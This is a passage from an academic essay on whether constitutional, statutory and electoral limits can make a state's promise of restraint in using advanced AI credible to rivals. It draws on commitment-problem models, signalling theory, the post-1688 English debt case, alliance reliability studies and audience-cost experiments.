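# Domestic self-binding and the credibility of a state's promises of AI restraint

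## Why states doubt each other's promises, and what self-binding is

A state practises domestic self-binding when it limits its own future choices through its constitution, statutes or political procedures. Political scientists study it partly because states have long had trouble believing each other's promises. No court or police force stands above governments to make them keep their word, so a government that promises not to use its strength against a neighbour needs some other way to make the neighbour believe it. One possible way is to accept limits that its own judges, legislators and voters enforce.

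Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which the United States builds AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country does. Some writers expect such a lead to produce a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder secure its preferred outcome against all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that this is possible, since the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. A rival government may still fear it and, if it thinks its country's survival is at stake, may attack before the lead arrives. Writers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the risk as significant. One remedy is a restraint promise, in which a state promises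 not to use advanced AI to coerce, attack or destroy other states. Such a promise is hard to make credible, for reasons that predate AI.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two states, A and B, want the same piece of territory and are evenly matched today. A expects to be much stronger in five years and promises not to exploit that strength. B must decide now whether to believe the promise.

To illustrate B's position with invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 1 in each five-year round and each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it, so holding the territory for ever is worth 10. Each side loses 1 if they fight a war, and the winner keeps the whole territory for ever. Today each side would win with probability one half, so a war today is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to each. Splitting the territory evenly for ever is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the split.

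But in five years, A's chance of winning rises to 0.8. A war is then worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to B, so B will accept any share worth at least 1, which is a tenth of the territory. A can demand the other nine-tenths, worth 9 to it, whereas keeping its promise would leave it with 5. B can foresee this today. Even if A hands over the whole territory for the first five years, B gets 1 now and a tenth afterwards, for a total of 1.9, while attacking at once is worth 4. So B attacks, and both sides end up with less than the split would have given them.

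This is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would like fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. The political scientist James Fearon set out this structure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In its general form, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight each round carries relative to the one before. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks.

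In the example, war breaks out even though B knows A's strength and motives exactly and A would rather avoid it. As Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not a later attack. He adds that the rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since it may avoid an attack that way. A also loses by the war in the example, and would give up something to be believed.

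Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result. A rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which limits how much it can credibly promise to leave the other. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the shift exceeds the bargaining surplus. The shift is the change in what the rising state could secure through war, and the surplus is what peace leaves over once each side has received what it could win by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2 and the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, so there is no safe bargain. If A's chances rose only to 0.7, the shift would be 1.4, and peace could hold provided that A asked for no more than it could get by fighting.

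Real governments also don't know what the other side wants, a problem Fearon set aside, and talk does little to solve it. If a state risks nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one serves it best, so the listener learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

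A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. Others can believe a promise to different degrees. Suppose A and B split the territory now, and B is unsure whether A will keep its promise. Attacking is worth 4 to B, while waiting is worth 5 if the promise holds and 1.4 if it fails, so B waits if it thinks the promise has more than about a 72 per cent chance of holding. If A concedes the whole territory for the first round, a 58 per cent chance is enough. Patell and Guest make the same point about AI, arguing that a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse one, than if it is sure of both.

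### Threats, assurances and what a signal costs

Most of the theory of credible commitment developed from the study of threats, which are promises to do harm if the other side misbehaves. A promise of restraint is an assurance, meaning a promise not to do harm if the other side cooperates. Some devices that make threats believable do little for assurances.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a promise more credible. A hand-tying signal harms the leader only if the leader breaks the promise, as when a president makes a public vow and would lose face at home by breaking it. A sunk-cost signal imposes a burden on the state immediately, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is the standard example, though not a pure one, because it also improves the odds of winning and so changes what the state will want to do. Martin (2010), in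 *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating two things that scholars had often confused: creating a commitment, which tying hands does, and revealing what kind of state one is dealing with, which sinking costs does.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its conduct, which completes the scheme with two more types. The state bears installment costs later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. It bears reducible costs up front but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

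Patell and Guest show that sunk costs have a particular weakness as assurances, because a state that means to cheat can gain more from being trusted than one that means to keep its promise. In the earlier example, if A means to keep its promise, being trusted is worth 5 to it, against 4 for a war now, so it would spend up to 1 to win B's trust. If A means to cheat, being trusted is worth half the territory now and nine-tenths later, or 8.6, so it would spend up to 4.6. A dishonest A would therefore spend any sum that an honest A would, and B learns nothing from the spending. Hand-tying avoids this problem because it penalizes A only if it cheats. Patell and Guest accordingly reverse Fearon's definition, in which hand-tying penalizes backing down from a threat, so that for a promise of restraint it penalizes the aggression.

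It is less clear how well either device works in practice, and most of the tests concern threats. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found through a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament that both kinds of signal affected their judgments of another state's resolve. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American military threats since 1970, reports results that cast doubt on both theories. Neither study shows that a rival would take a domestic legal limit as proof of good intentions.

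### Binding oneself

The usual example of self-binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast, stopped their ears with wax, and ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster built a general account on the story, in which a person who expects to choose badly later can act now to remove the choice. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he was more doubtful about applying it to constitutions, since the people who write them are often binding somebody else, such as their opponents or successors. This doubt hardly matters to B, which wants A's later government to be bound, whoever does the binding.

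Ulysses bound himself to guard against his own weakness, but binding oneself can also influence other people. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract, the seller can only take the offer or leave it. Governments can do something similar. If a statute fixes an American negotiator's position, and Congress plainly will not reconvene in time to change it, the other side can see that the position is firm. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

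Schelling's negotiators bind themselves to get more, while a state that promises restraint binds itself to make others feel safe. The mechanism has the same weakness in both cases. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him. The negotiation shifts to whoever holds the contract, so the commitment is only as strong as that person's unwillingness to release the buyer. When the limit is domestic, a legislature, a court or an electorate can release the state from it.

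### How hard each limit is to undo

Domestic limits vary widely in how hard they are to remove. In the United States, the focus of most of the AI literature, they can be ranked fairly clearly by that difficulty.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | A limit of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment, then three-quarters of the states to ratify it | Congress's power to declare war |
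| Statute | Majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The War Powers Resolution, under which a president must report the use of force within 48 hours |
| Executive order or other presidential directive | The signature of the sitting president | A no-first-strike policy for AI-enabled weapons, which Patell and Guest suggest |
| Department policy | A decision by the head of the department, or an instruction from the president | The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons |
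| Public pledge | No legal step at all | A vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |

Executive orders and department policies are about equally binding for most purposes, because a president can usually undo either. Commitments that are harder to undo also give foreign governments more warning. The fastest constitutional amendment in American history, which lowered the voting age in 1971, took about a hundred days from congressional passage to ratification, all of it in public. A president can revoke an order in an afternoon, and some presidential directives on national security are secret. None of the near-term institutional measures that Patell and Guest sketch is a constitutional amendment.

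An executive can also escape a legal limit without repealing it, through waiver, reinterpretation, secrecy or a declaration of emergency. These methods are called executive override. A clause that is hard to repeal but that officials can reinterpret at will may bind less than a plain statute that is easier to repeal.

### The argument in five premises

Domestic self-binding can make a state's promises of restraint credible only if all of the following conditions hold, at least well enough to keep a rival from acting on its doubts.

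1. The limit is public and precise.
2. Someone inside the state can penalise a breach, and will.
3. Outsiders can see a breach.
4. The limit outlasts the government that made it.
5. The penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the limit, even in an emergency or after a power shift.

Schelling argues that a pledge of reputation works only if other people know what was pledged. Precise commitments are harder to write when technology is changing. A 2014 bill on consultation before war, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week. Patell and Guest observe that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside the bill because it could involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

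Domestic enforcers may lack either the ability or the willingness to penalise a broken promise. A court may want to enforce a limit but have no power to hear the case. Voters can remove a leader but may not want to do so for the benefit of a foreign adversary, which casts doubt on audience costs, the political losses leaders suffer at home for breaking public commitments. Secrecy can also hide violations from both domestic enforcers and foreign observers. For its most sensitive weapons programmes, the Pentagon can waive normal reporting and inform only a handful of people on the relevant congressional committees, leaving the rest of Congress unable to punish violations it doesn't know about.

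Promises are hard to make durable because governments change. The officials who make a promise may leave, and those who stay may want different things once they could gain overwhelming power, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Law is supposed to help because it stays in force when officials leave. But Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" alongside anarchy among states as settings in which actors cannot commit to future bargains. The commitment problem that A hoped to escape by turning to its own institutions therefore exists inside them too.

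The example of A and B matters most for the size of the penalty. Once A has grown strong, breaking its promise raises its share from 5 to 9. A domestic penalty has to outweigh this gain of 4, which is four times the value of the whole territory for five years. The gain grows with the shift in power, while the penalty may not. The state gains the territory, but a president or minister bears the penalty. This can favour restraint, since a leader may care more about losing office than about the national gain. Fearon noted that domestic costs of this sort make sense only if the state is seen as a leader acting on behalf of a public, rather than as a single actor. That public may also share in the gain, however.

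Even where all five premises hold, foreigners can observe a limit without the state owing it to them. A constitution or a statute is an arrangement between a government and its own people, and B is not a party to it. The legislature that passed the limit can repeal it without asking B, just as the third party in Schelling's bet can release the buyer without asking the seller. A citizen of A who might have sued over a breach can also choose not to. B is relying on A's citizens to insist on a right that belongs to them, when insisting may disadvantage them and B has no right to demand that they do.

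## The claim that democracies keep their promises better

Many political scientists believe that a democracy's voters, legislators and judges make its government keep its promises, even to foreigners, and they call this the democratic advantage. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her book, Myrick (2026) describes three parts of this advantage. Democracies keep their foreign policies fairly stable despite regular elections, signal their intentions to adversaries more credibly, and keep their commitments to allies. She attributes all three to accountability, because a democratic leader answers both to the public and to other parts of government, such as an opposition party, a legislature or a court. A promise of AI restraint fits this scheme awkwardly because a state would make it to an adversary but would have to keep it for years, like a promise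 to an ally.

### England's debts after 1688

The best-known historical case for the thesis concerns debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why people who had been afraid to lend to England's kings began lending the government enormous sums after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

In the early seventeenth century the English Crown often forced its subjects to lend. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year ended he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

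A king who treats lenders this way will find it harder to borrow again, but North and Weingast explain why this often didn't deter him. When war threatened his throne, a king cared far more about money now than about loans in ten years' time, which means that δ in the earlier example fell. A ruler also had less to lose by cheating one group once he had found a richer source of funds. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

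After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament represented people with money to lend, so a default would have needed the consent of those it would hurt. In 1694 lenders founded the Bank of England to handle the government's loans. New loans went through the Bank, so a government that stopped paying interest on an old loan would have had trouble drawing on a new one. Parliament had also removed two kings by then, so William had reason to fear its opposition.

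In return Parliament voted enough tax to keep the government solvent, which removed much of the king's motive for defaulting. North and Weingast treat this as essential. Earlier reforms had taken powers away from the Crown but left it short of money, and the abuses came back.

The English government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 per cent of GNP. Even so, the rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The annual interest on £1 million at 14 per cent would cover nearly £4.7 million at 3 per cent. In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Weingast argued that if creditors can punish leaders who default, a state can borrow more at lower rates, which helps it to outlast a rival whose ruler can default at will. They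 applied the argument to England's long rivalry with France and to the Cold War.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the settlement of 1688–89 caused. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, asks whether it changed the course of politics or only summed up changes that had already happened. North and Weingast themselves note that the later Stuarts borrowed over a million pounds before they suspended payments in 1672.

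The pattern is also weaker in poorer countries today. On his blog *The Price of Power*, Nikhil Kalyanpur describes Sebastian Saiegh's finding that democracies in the developing world are more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts, and pay about the same interest after adjusting for risk. Kalyanpur traces the problem to Schultz and Weingast's assumption that a government's creditors take part in its domestic politics. A government that defaults on its own citizens may lose their votes, but one that defaults on foreigners may gain votes by keeping taxes down. A rival that relies on a promise of AI restraint is more like the foreign bondholder than the London merchant.

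### Veto players, oppositions and voters

In North and Weingast's account, the Crown, Parliament and the courts all became veto players, meaning persons or bodies whose consent a government needs to change a policy. More generally, the more veto players there are, the more groups can block a breach that would hurt them.

Additional veto players protect a promise only if breaking it requires their consent. Suppose state A's law forbids a certain kind of attack and only the legislature can lift the ban. Each additional veto player then makes the attack less likely. But if A's president can order the attack on his own authority, the legislature has to pass a new law to stop him, and additional veto players make that harder.

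Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) focuses more on information. Opposition parties want to replace the government, and they know a good deal about the country's interests and politics. When they support a threat, a foreign state can infer that the threat is serious, and when they attack it, the foreign state has reason to suspect a bluff. Something similar might work for restraint if an opposition party learned that the government was preparing to break its promise and thought that exposing this would win votes. Both conditions are doubtful when the plans are secret and the promise was made to an unpopular rival.

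Other writers put more weight on the public. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz, in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), argued that the preferences of a large electorate change more slowly than those of individual rulers, and found that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. Charles Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), adds that open government lets foreigners examine a democracy's intentions before signing agreements, and that constitutional procedures carry commitments over from one leader to the next. Some authoritarian governments have institutions with similar effects. Stable public preferences help B only if the public consistently wants restraint.

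### Reassuring weaker states after 1945

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) comes closest to the problem of a promise of restraint, because it concerns a state so strong that others had reason to fear it. After the Second World War, weaker states could have formed a coalition against the United States, as weaker states had often done against dominant powers. Ikenberry argues that many of them joined an American-led order instead because there were limits on how arbitrarily the United States could use its overwhelming power. Some of these limits came from international institutions and others from American democracy. Foreign governments could follow debates in Congress and the press, lobby officials and legislators, and rely on the separation of powers to slow sudden policy changes.

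But most of these states also wanted American protection against the Soviet Union, so they had a reason to accept American leadership even if American democracy did nothing to reassure them. The Soviet Union could watch the same elections and congressional hearings, and it armed itself against the United States anyway. The two governments had many other grounds for hostility, so this does not prove that American institutions did nothing to reassure Moscow. It does mean that Ikenberry's case is mainly about friendly states that feared the Soviet Union more than the United States.

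### Alliances in war

Alliances allow a statistical test, because a treaty records a promise and a war shows whether the ally keeps it. Early studies suggested that allies join each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell pointed out in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that those studies overlooked what the treaties required. Many alliances apply only to particular conflicts, so an ally that stays out of some other war has not broken its promise. They coded the terms of each treaty and found that allies had honoured about three-quarters of the commitments that came due between 1816 and 1944.

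Brett Ashley Leeds then studied which states break the other quarter. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), she found that non-democracies violated their commitments more often than democracies, which supports the thesis. But major powers also violated them more often than minor ones, and so did states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. A United States with a large lead in AI would be a democracy, which predicts that it would keep its promises, but it would also be a major power whose power had recently changed, and both of those predict the opposite.

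Promises may also fail when a new leader takes office. Among bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001, non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early after a leader came to power with the support of different groups in society from those that had backed the previous leader. In democracies, such a change in support had no effect on whether alliances ended early. This is some of the better evidence that a democratic commitment can outlast the government that made it. However, governments end alliances publicly, and they could break a promise of AI restraint in secret.

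Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), which found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid. They argue that signing an alliance demands little of a government at first, and that by the time the ally needs help, elections may have produced a majority that doesn't want to give it. Part of the disagreement is probably about measurement, since an ally that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has kept its promise even though it did not intervene.

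Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, accept that democracies honour their alliances at higher rates than autocracies, but they attribute the difference to states' geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege rather than to domestic institutions. They note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend all NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. This example is only suggestive, because a state can arm itself and still trust its ally. If Nieman and Gibler are right about the general pattern, democracies have kept more promises because they have had less opportunity or reason to break them, and a democracy with much to gain from breaking a promise would be no more reliable than any other state.

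### Whether states sign only what they would keep anyway

Beth Simmons studied a different kind of promise in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement commit not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Simmons found that countries with a strong rule of law kept this promise more often. Once she controlled for the rule of law, more democratic countries were, if anything, more likely to break it. B might therefore learn more from A's courts than from its elections, provided that the courts can hear cases about weapons as readily as cases about currency.

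A record of kept promises is weak evidence of reliability if states sign only the promises that suit them. Suppose two governments would each keep nine in ten easy promises and three in ten hard ones. One signs five of each and keeps six of the ten. The other signs ten easy promises and keeps nine. The second has the better record, but both are equally likely to keep a hard promise.

Jana von Stein raised this objection to Simmons's work in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Governments that accepted Article VIII already differed from those that did not, partly because the IMF encouraged countries to accept it when they were ready to comply. After she accounted for this, the treaty itself seemed to constrain them much less. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) by comparing countries that had signed with similar countries that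 had not. They agreed that selection occurs but found that signatories still imposed fewer restrictions than their matches. The reply is strong, but matching can only balance differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's private determination to comply.

Democracies seem to be especially selective about what they promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argue that because democratic leaders expect to face serious consequences for violations, they design agreements they are likely to keep. In alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003, democracies were more likely to promise consultation than to commit in advance to fight, and their defence pacts more often limited the circumstances in which they would have to fight.

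If A signs only promises it means to keep, B can infer A's intentions from its signature, even if no court or legislature ever has to enforce the promise. But B learns only what A intends before the power shift. B would also have to read the exceptions closely, since A can easily keep a promise that allows most of what it might want to do.

### Polarization and the United States since 2025

Myrick argues that polarization is eroding all parts of the democratic advantage. She distinguishes ideological polarization, a growing distance between the parties' policies, from affective polarization, in which people increasingly dislike the other party and its supporters. Before the 2024 presidential election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to invented foreign crises. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. Respondents tended to approve of what their own party's president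 did and to disapprove when the other party's president did the same thing. A president has little to fear from supporters who behave this way. Schultz's argument relies on foreign governments learning from the opposition's criticism, but they can't learn much from it if the opposition would have criticised any policy.

Myrick's main case is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. An unwilling Congress can strengthen a negotiator's position, much as a fixed statute does in Schelling's account. But during these talks, Senator Tom Cotton told Iran's leaders in an open letter that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. The Obama administration concluded the agreement without bipartisan support, and the Trump administration withdrew from it. Myrick adds that presidents increasingly avoid the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs by using executive agreements or non-binding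 commitments, which a successor can abandon more easily.

Foreigners appear to notice these divisions. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran a survey experiment in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. They tested how confidence in American nuclear protection depends on which party is in power, how partisan the president is, how polarized the country is, and whether one party controls both the presidency and Congress. The party in power made little difference. A partisan president, polarization and divided government all lowered confidence.

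The result for divided government is awkward for the democratic advantage, because an opposition that controls part of Congress is a stronger veto player. Webley-Brown and Sukin's distinction between speed and scrutiny may help. An ally under attack wants its protector to act quickly, but it may also want someone to scrutinise the protector's decisions. A rival that fears an American attack has much more reason to want scrutiny than speed, so divided government could reassure Beijing even though it worries Australians. The experiment cannot settle this, because it covered only Americans and the publics of friendly countries.

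Some scholars now doubt that the constraint Ikenberry described still exists, and they trace its decline to well before 2025. Cable television and then social media made it easier for presidents to speak to their own supporters without persuading a broader public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the president sweeping powers to use force and conduct surveillance, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court did much to check him. The Senate failed to convict Trump after his impeachment over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. In his second term Trump has chosen loyal advisers, who restrain him less than his first-term advisers did. These scholars conclude that the United States may remain a democracy and still conduct its foreign policy like a country under one-man rule. Myrick observed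 in April 2026 that Trump had gone to war with Iran and that neither Congress nor the public had so far really constrained him. Most Republicans supported the war, although it fitted poorly with the foreign policy he had campaigned on.

The erosion is uneven. According to Myrick, foreign policy divides American parties less than it divides parties in many other democracies, and the annual defence policy bill is still less politically charged than comparable legislation. But the limits in place when A makes a promise give B little reassurance. If a democracy's constraints can weaken this much in one generation, B has to guess what A's institutions will look like after the power shift, as well as what A's leaders will want.

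### From debts and alliances to a new weapon

In the earlier example, B preferred waiting to attacking if it thought A's promise had more than about a 72 per cent chance of holding. Allies have kept about 75 per cent of their commitments in war, slightly above that threshold, but states chose to make those promises to friends. A promise of restraint protects a rival and is tested when the promiser has grown stronger, a change that Leeds found makes violations more likely.

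Alliances also differ from promises of restraint in that they require a state to fight rather than to hold back. If voters are as reluctant to pay for wars as Gartzke and Gleditsch suggest, democracies may be less reliable as allies but also less likely to attack their rivals. This reluctance matters less if an attack with AI needs few soldiers and little new money, or if the public learns of it only afterwards.

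The debt evidence is stronger on how self-binding works. It shows that a government can gain much by accepting limits it cannot remove alone, and that lenders will risk large sums relying on them. But a lender knows on the due date whether the government has paid, whereas B may never find out who attacked its computer networks. Parliament's grant of taxes has no obvious counterpart either. It gave William the means to fight France without robbing his creditors, so he lost little by keeping his promise. A comparable bargain over AI would have to give the leading state most of what it wanted without its having to coerce anyone.

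Neither record contains a close parallel to a democracy promising not to use a weapon that could disarm its rivals. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union, but no American law forbade it to. England's lenders kept their leverage because the government would need to borrow again for the next war. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing more from B, so its position would be closer to that of Edward I, who no longer needed his earlier lenders once the Italian merchants had arrived.

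## Audience costs: whether voters punish a broken promise of restraint

A president who publicly pledges never to use AI against another country's infrastructure has taken no legal step, so no court can hold him to the pledge. If anything holds him to it, it is the fear that voters will punish him for breaking it. Such audience costs would be an easy form of self-binding, because a leader can create them with a speech. But most research on them concerns leaders who threaten force and then back down, and voters may react differently to a leader who breaks a promise not to use force.

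### Fearon's model

The theory comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes the other will give up first. Neither leader knows whether the other would rather fight or concede. At any moment, either can attack, back down or escalate, for example by repeating a threat or moving troops. Because the public is watching, a leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home that grows as the confrontation goes on.

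Leaders who don't want a war therefore have reason to back down early, when doing so harms them less. The longer a leader stays in the crisis, the more likely the other side thinks he is to fight. Eventually he may have more to lose by backing down than by going to war, and a rival who can see this must either concede or fight. If both leaders reach this point before either has learned enough about the other, they go to war.

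A higher audience cost makes bluffing less attractive, which gives B more reason to believe A's threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's leader threatens war to win a concession worth 4 but does not intend to fight. If B refuses, he backs down and incurs the audience cost. When that cost is 1, bluffing is worthwhile on average if B gives way more than one time in five. When it is 5, B has to give way more than five times in nine. The cost can also change what a leader does after he has made a threat. If war would leave him 3 worse off and backing down would leave him 5 worse off, he will fight over an issue that he would not have fought over before the threat.

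In Fearon's model, once a crisis has begun, each side's publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down. That depends on which leader would suffer more at home for backing down. Fearon expected democratic leaders to suffer more, and so expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

### Survey experiments on broken threats

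In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether the public punishes leaders who back down. He gave Americans an invented story in which one country invades its neighbour. Some read that the president kept the United States out, and others read that he threatened force and then did nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the second president, although the United States stayed out of the war in both stories. Asked why they disapproved, 72 per cent cited the president's inconsistency.

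Real presidents usually give a reason for changing course. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested how people respond when a president says new information changed his mind. In their experiment, 33 per cent of respondents approved of a president who stayed out from the start, and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat, then backed down citing new information. The six-point difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a penalty.

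These experiments also leave unclear what respondents were punishing. Unlike a president who stays out, one who threatens war and then retreats has both made a threat and contradicted himself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the inconsistency cost, which is the traditional audience cost, from a belligerence cost, which the public imposes for threatening force at all. Their results suggest that the earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), made a similar criticism and added that respondents may think a president who has to back down is incompetent.

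Inconsistency costs arise only if the president made a promise, so they give B a reason to want a promise of restraint. Belligerence costs would fall on any president who started a war the public disliked, whether or not he had promised anything. They could still protect B, but a promise would not increase them.

### The historical record

Historians and political scientists have looked for the same punishment in real crises and found little of it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and concluded that audience costs rarely played a significant part. They found no case in which a public that had opposed military action punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who did punish a leader for retreating had usually wanted a hard line before the threat, so they may have been punishing the policy of retreat rather than the broken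 word.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other on the upper Nile, shows how hard it is to separate audience costs from the public's anger at a rival. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought this had left him unable to retreat. But by then the British public was already furious about the French advance, and hardliners in his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard conclude that public anger explains why Salisbury committed himself, so audience costs add little to the explanation.

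Critics of audience cost theory also argue that leaders avoid the clear commitments the theory depends on. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, found no threat that committed a leader to a fight he had not already been willing to have. Leaders warned vaguely of "grave consequences" and left themselves ways out. A leader who wants to retreat can say that the opponent's action was not the kind he meant, or that he has already responded in another way. A pledge to use AI "responsibly" would leave a leader at least as much room to back out.

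Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence that audience costs had shaped them. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, found that threats by democracies have been no more successful than threats by other states. It also showed that the databases behind earlier statistical studies, which had seemed to support the theory by showing that democracies tend to prevail in disputes, consisted largely of cases in which no leader had made a relevant threat.

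Defenders of the theory reply that historians should not expect to see much punishment. In *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), Schultz pointed out that if the punishment for backing down is severe, leaders will make only the threats they mean to carry out, and opponents will tend to concede before anyone has to retreat. The more severe the punishment, the less often it appears in the record. The same reasoning would apply to restraint, since a president who expected severe punishment for breaking a promise would keep it, and nobody would see the punishment.

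Schultz's reply is correct as far as it goes, but a theory that predicts little visible punishment is hard to tell from one in which voters don't care. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can examine what happened next. They judge that the public punished a leader for backing down in the Iranian hostage crisis but not in the Suez crisis of 1956. Schultz's argument also fails to explain why leaders make vague threats. If audience costs gave a democracy a strong bargaining advantage, its leaders should often want to make clear commitments.

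A signal works only if the other side understands it. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced the blockade on television, which should have made retreat very damaging for him politically. But Trachtenberg found little sign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave serious weight to American domestic politics. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an experiment that put 1,404 Americans in the adversary's position. They read about a foreign country that disputed an American military base in a neighbouring state. Its leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat.

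This suggests that people in a target state can understand how audience costs work. However, respondents expected the drop to be about as large in a dictatorship (30 points) as in a democracy (27 points), and they thought both kinds of leader were about equally likely to carry out the threat. If officials in a rival state think the same way, audience costs may make American promises more credible without giving a democracy any advantage over an autocracy in making them. But those officials may reason differently from a sample of the American public, and Khrushchev's behaviour suggests that some do.

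### Breaking a promise not to fight

Audience costs are less effective at enforcing a promise of restraint than a threat. A leader who backs down from a threat is punished without having got what he demanded, while a leader who breaks a promise of restraint is punished after gaining whatever his attack has won. B can test a threat by refusing to give way, but it can test a promise of restraint only by waiting to see whether A attacks. It is also easy to see when a leader fails to carry out a threat, whereas an attack that breaks a promise may be secret.

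The best direct comparison comes from Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, who surveyed 2,226 Americans online in 2014. They used Tomz's invasion story but added versions in which the president said the United States would stay out and then sent the military anyway, which they called backing in. To test the effect of an excuse, they told some respondents that the president had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with his change of course.

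| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent the military | 41% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent the military, citing new information | 51% |
| The United States would fight if the invasion continued | Sent the military | 53% |
| The United States would fight if the invasion continued | Did nothing | 29% |
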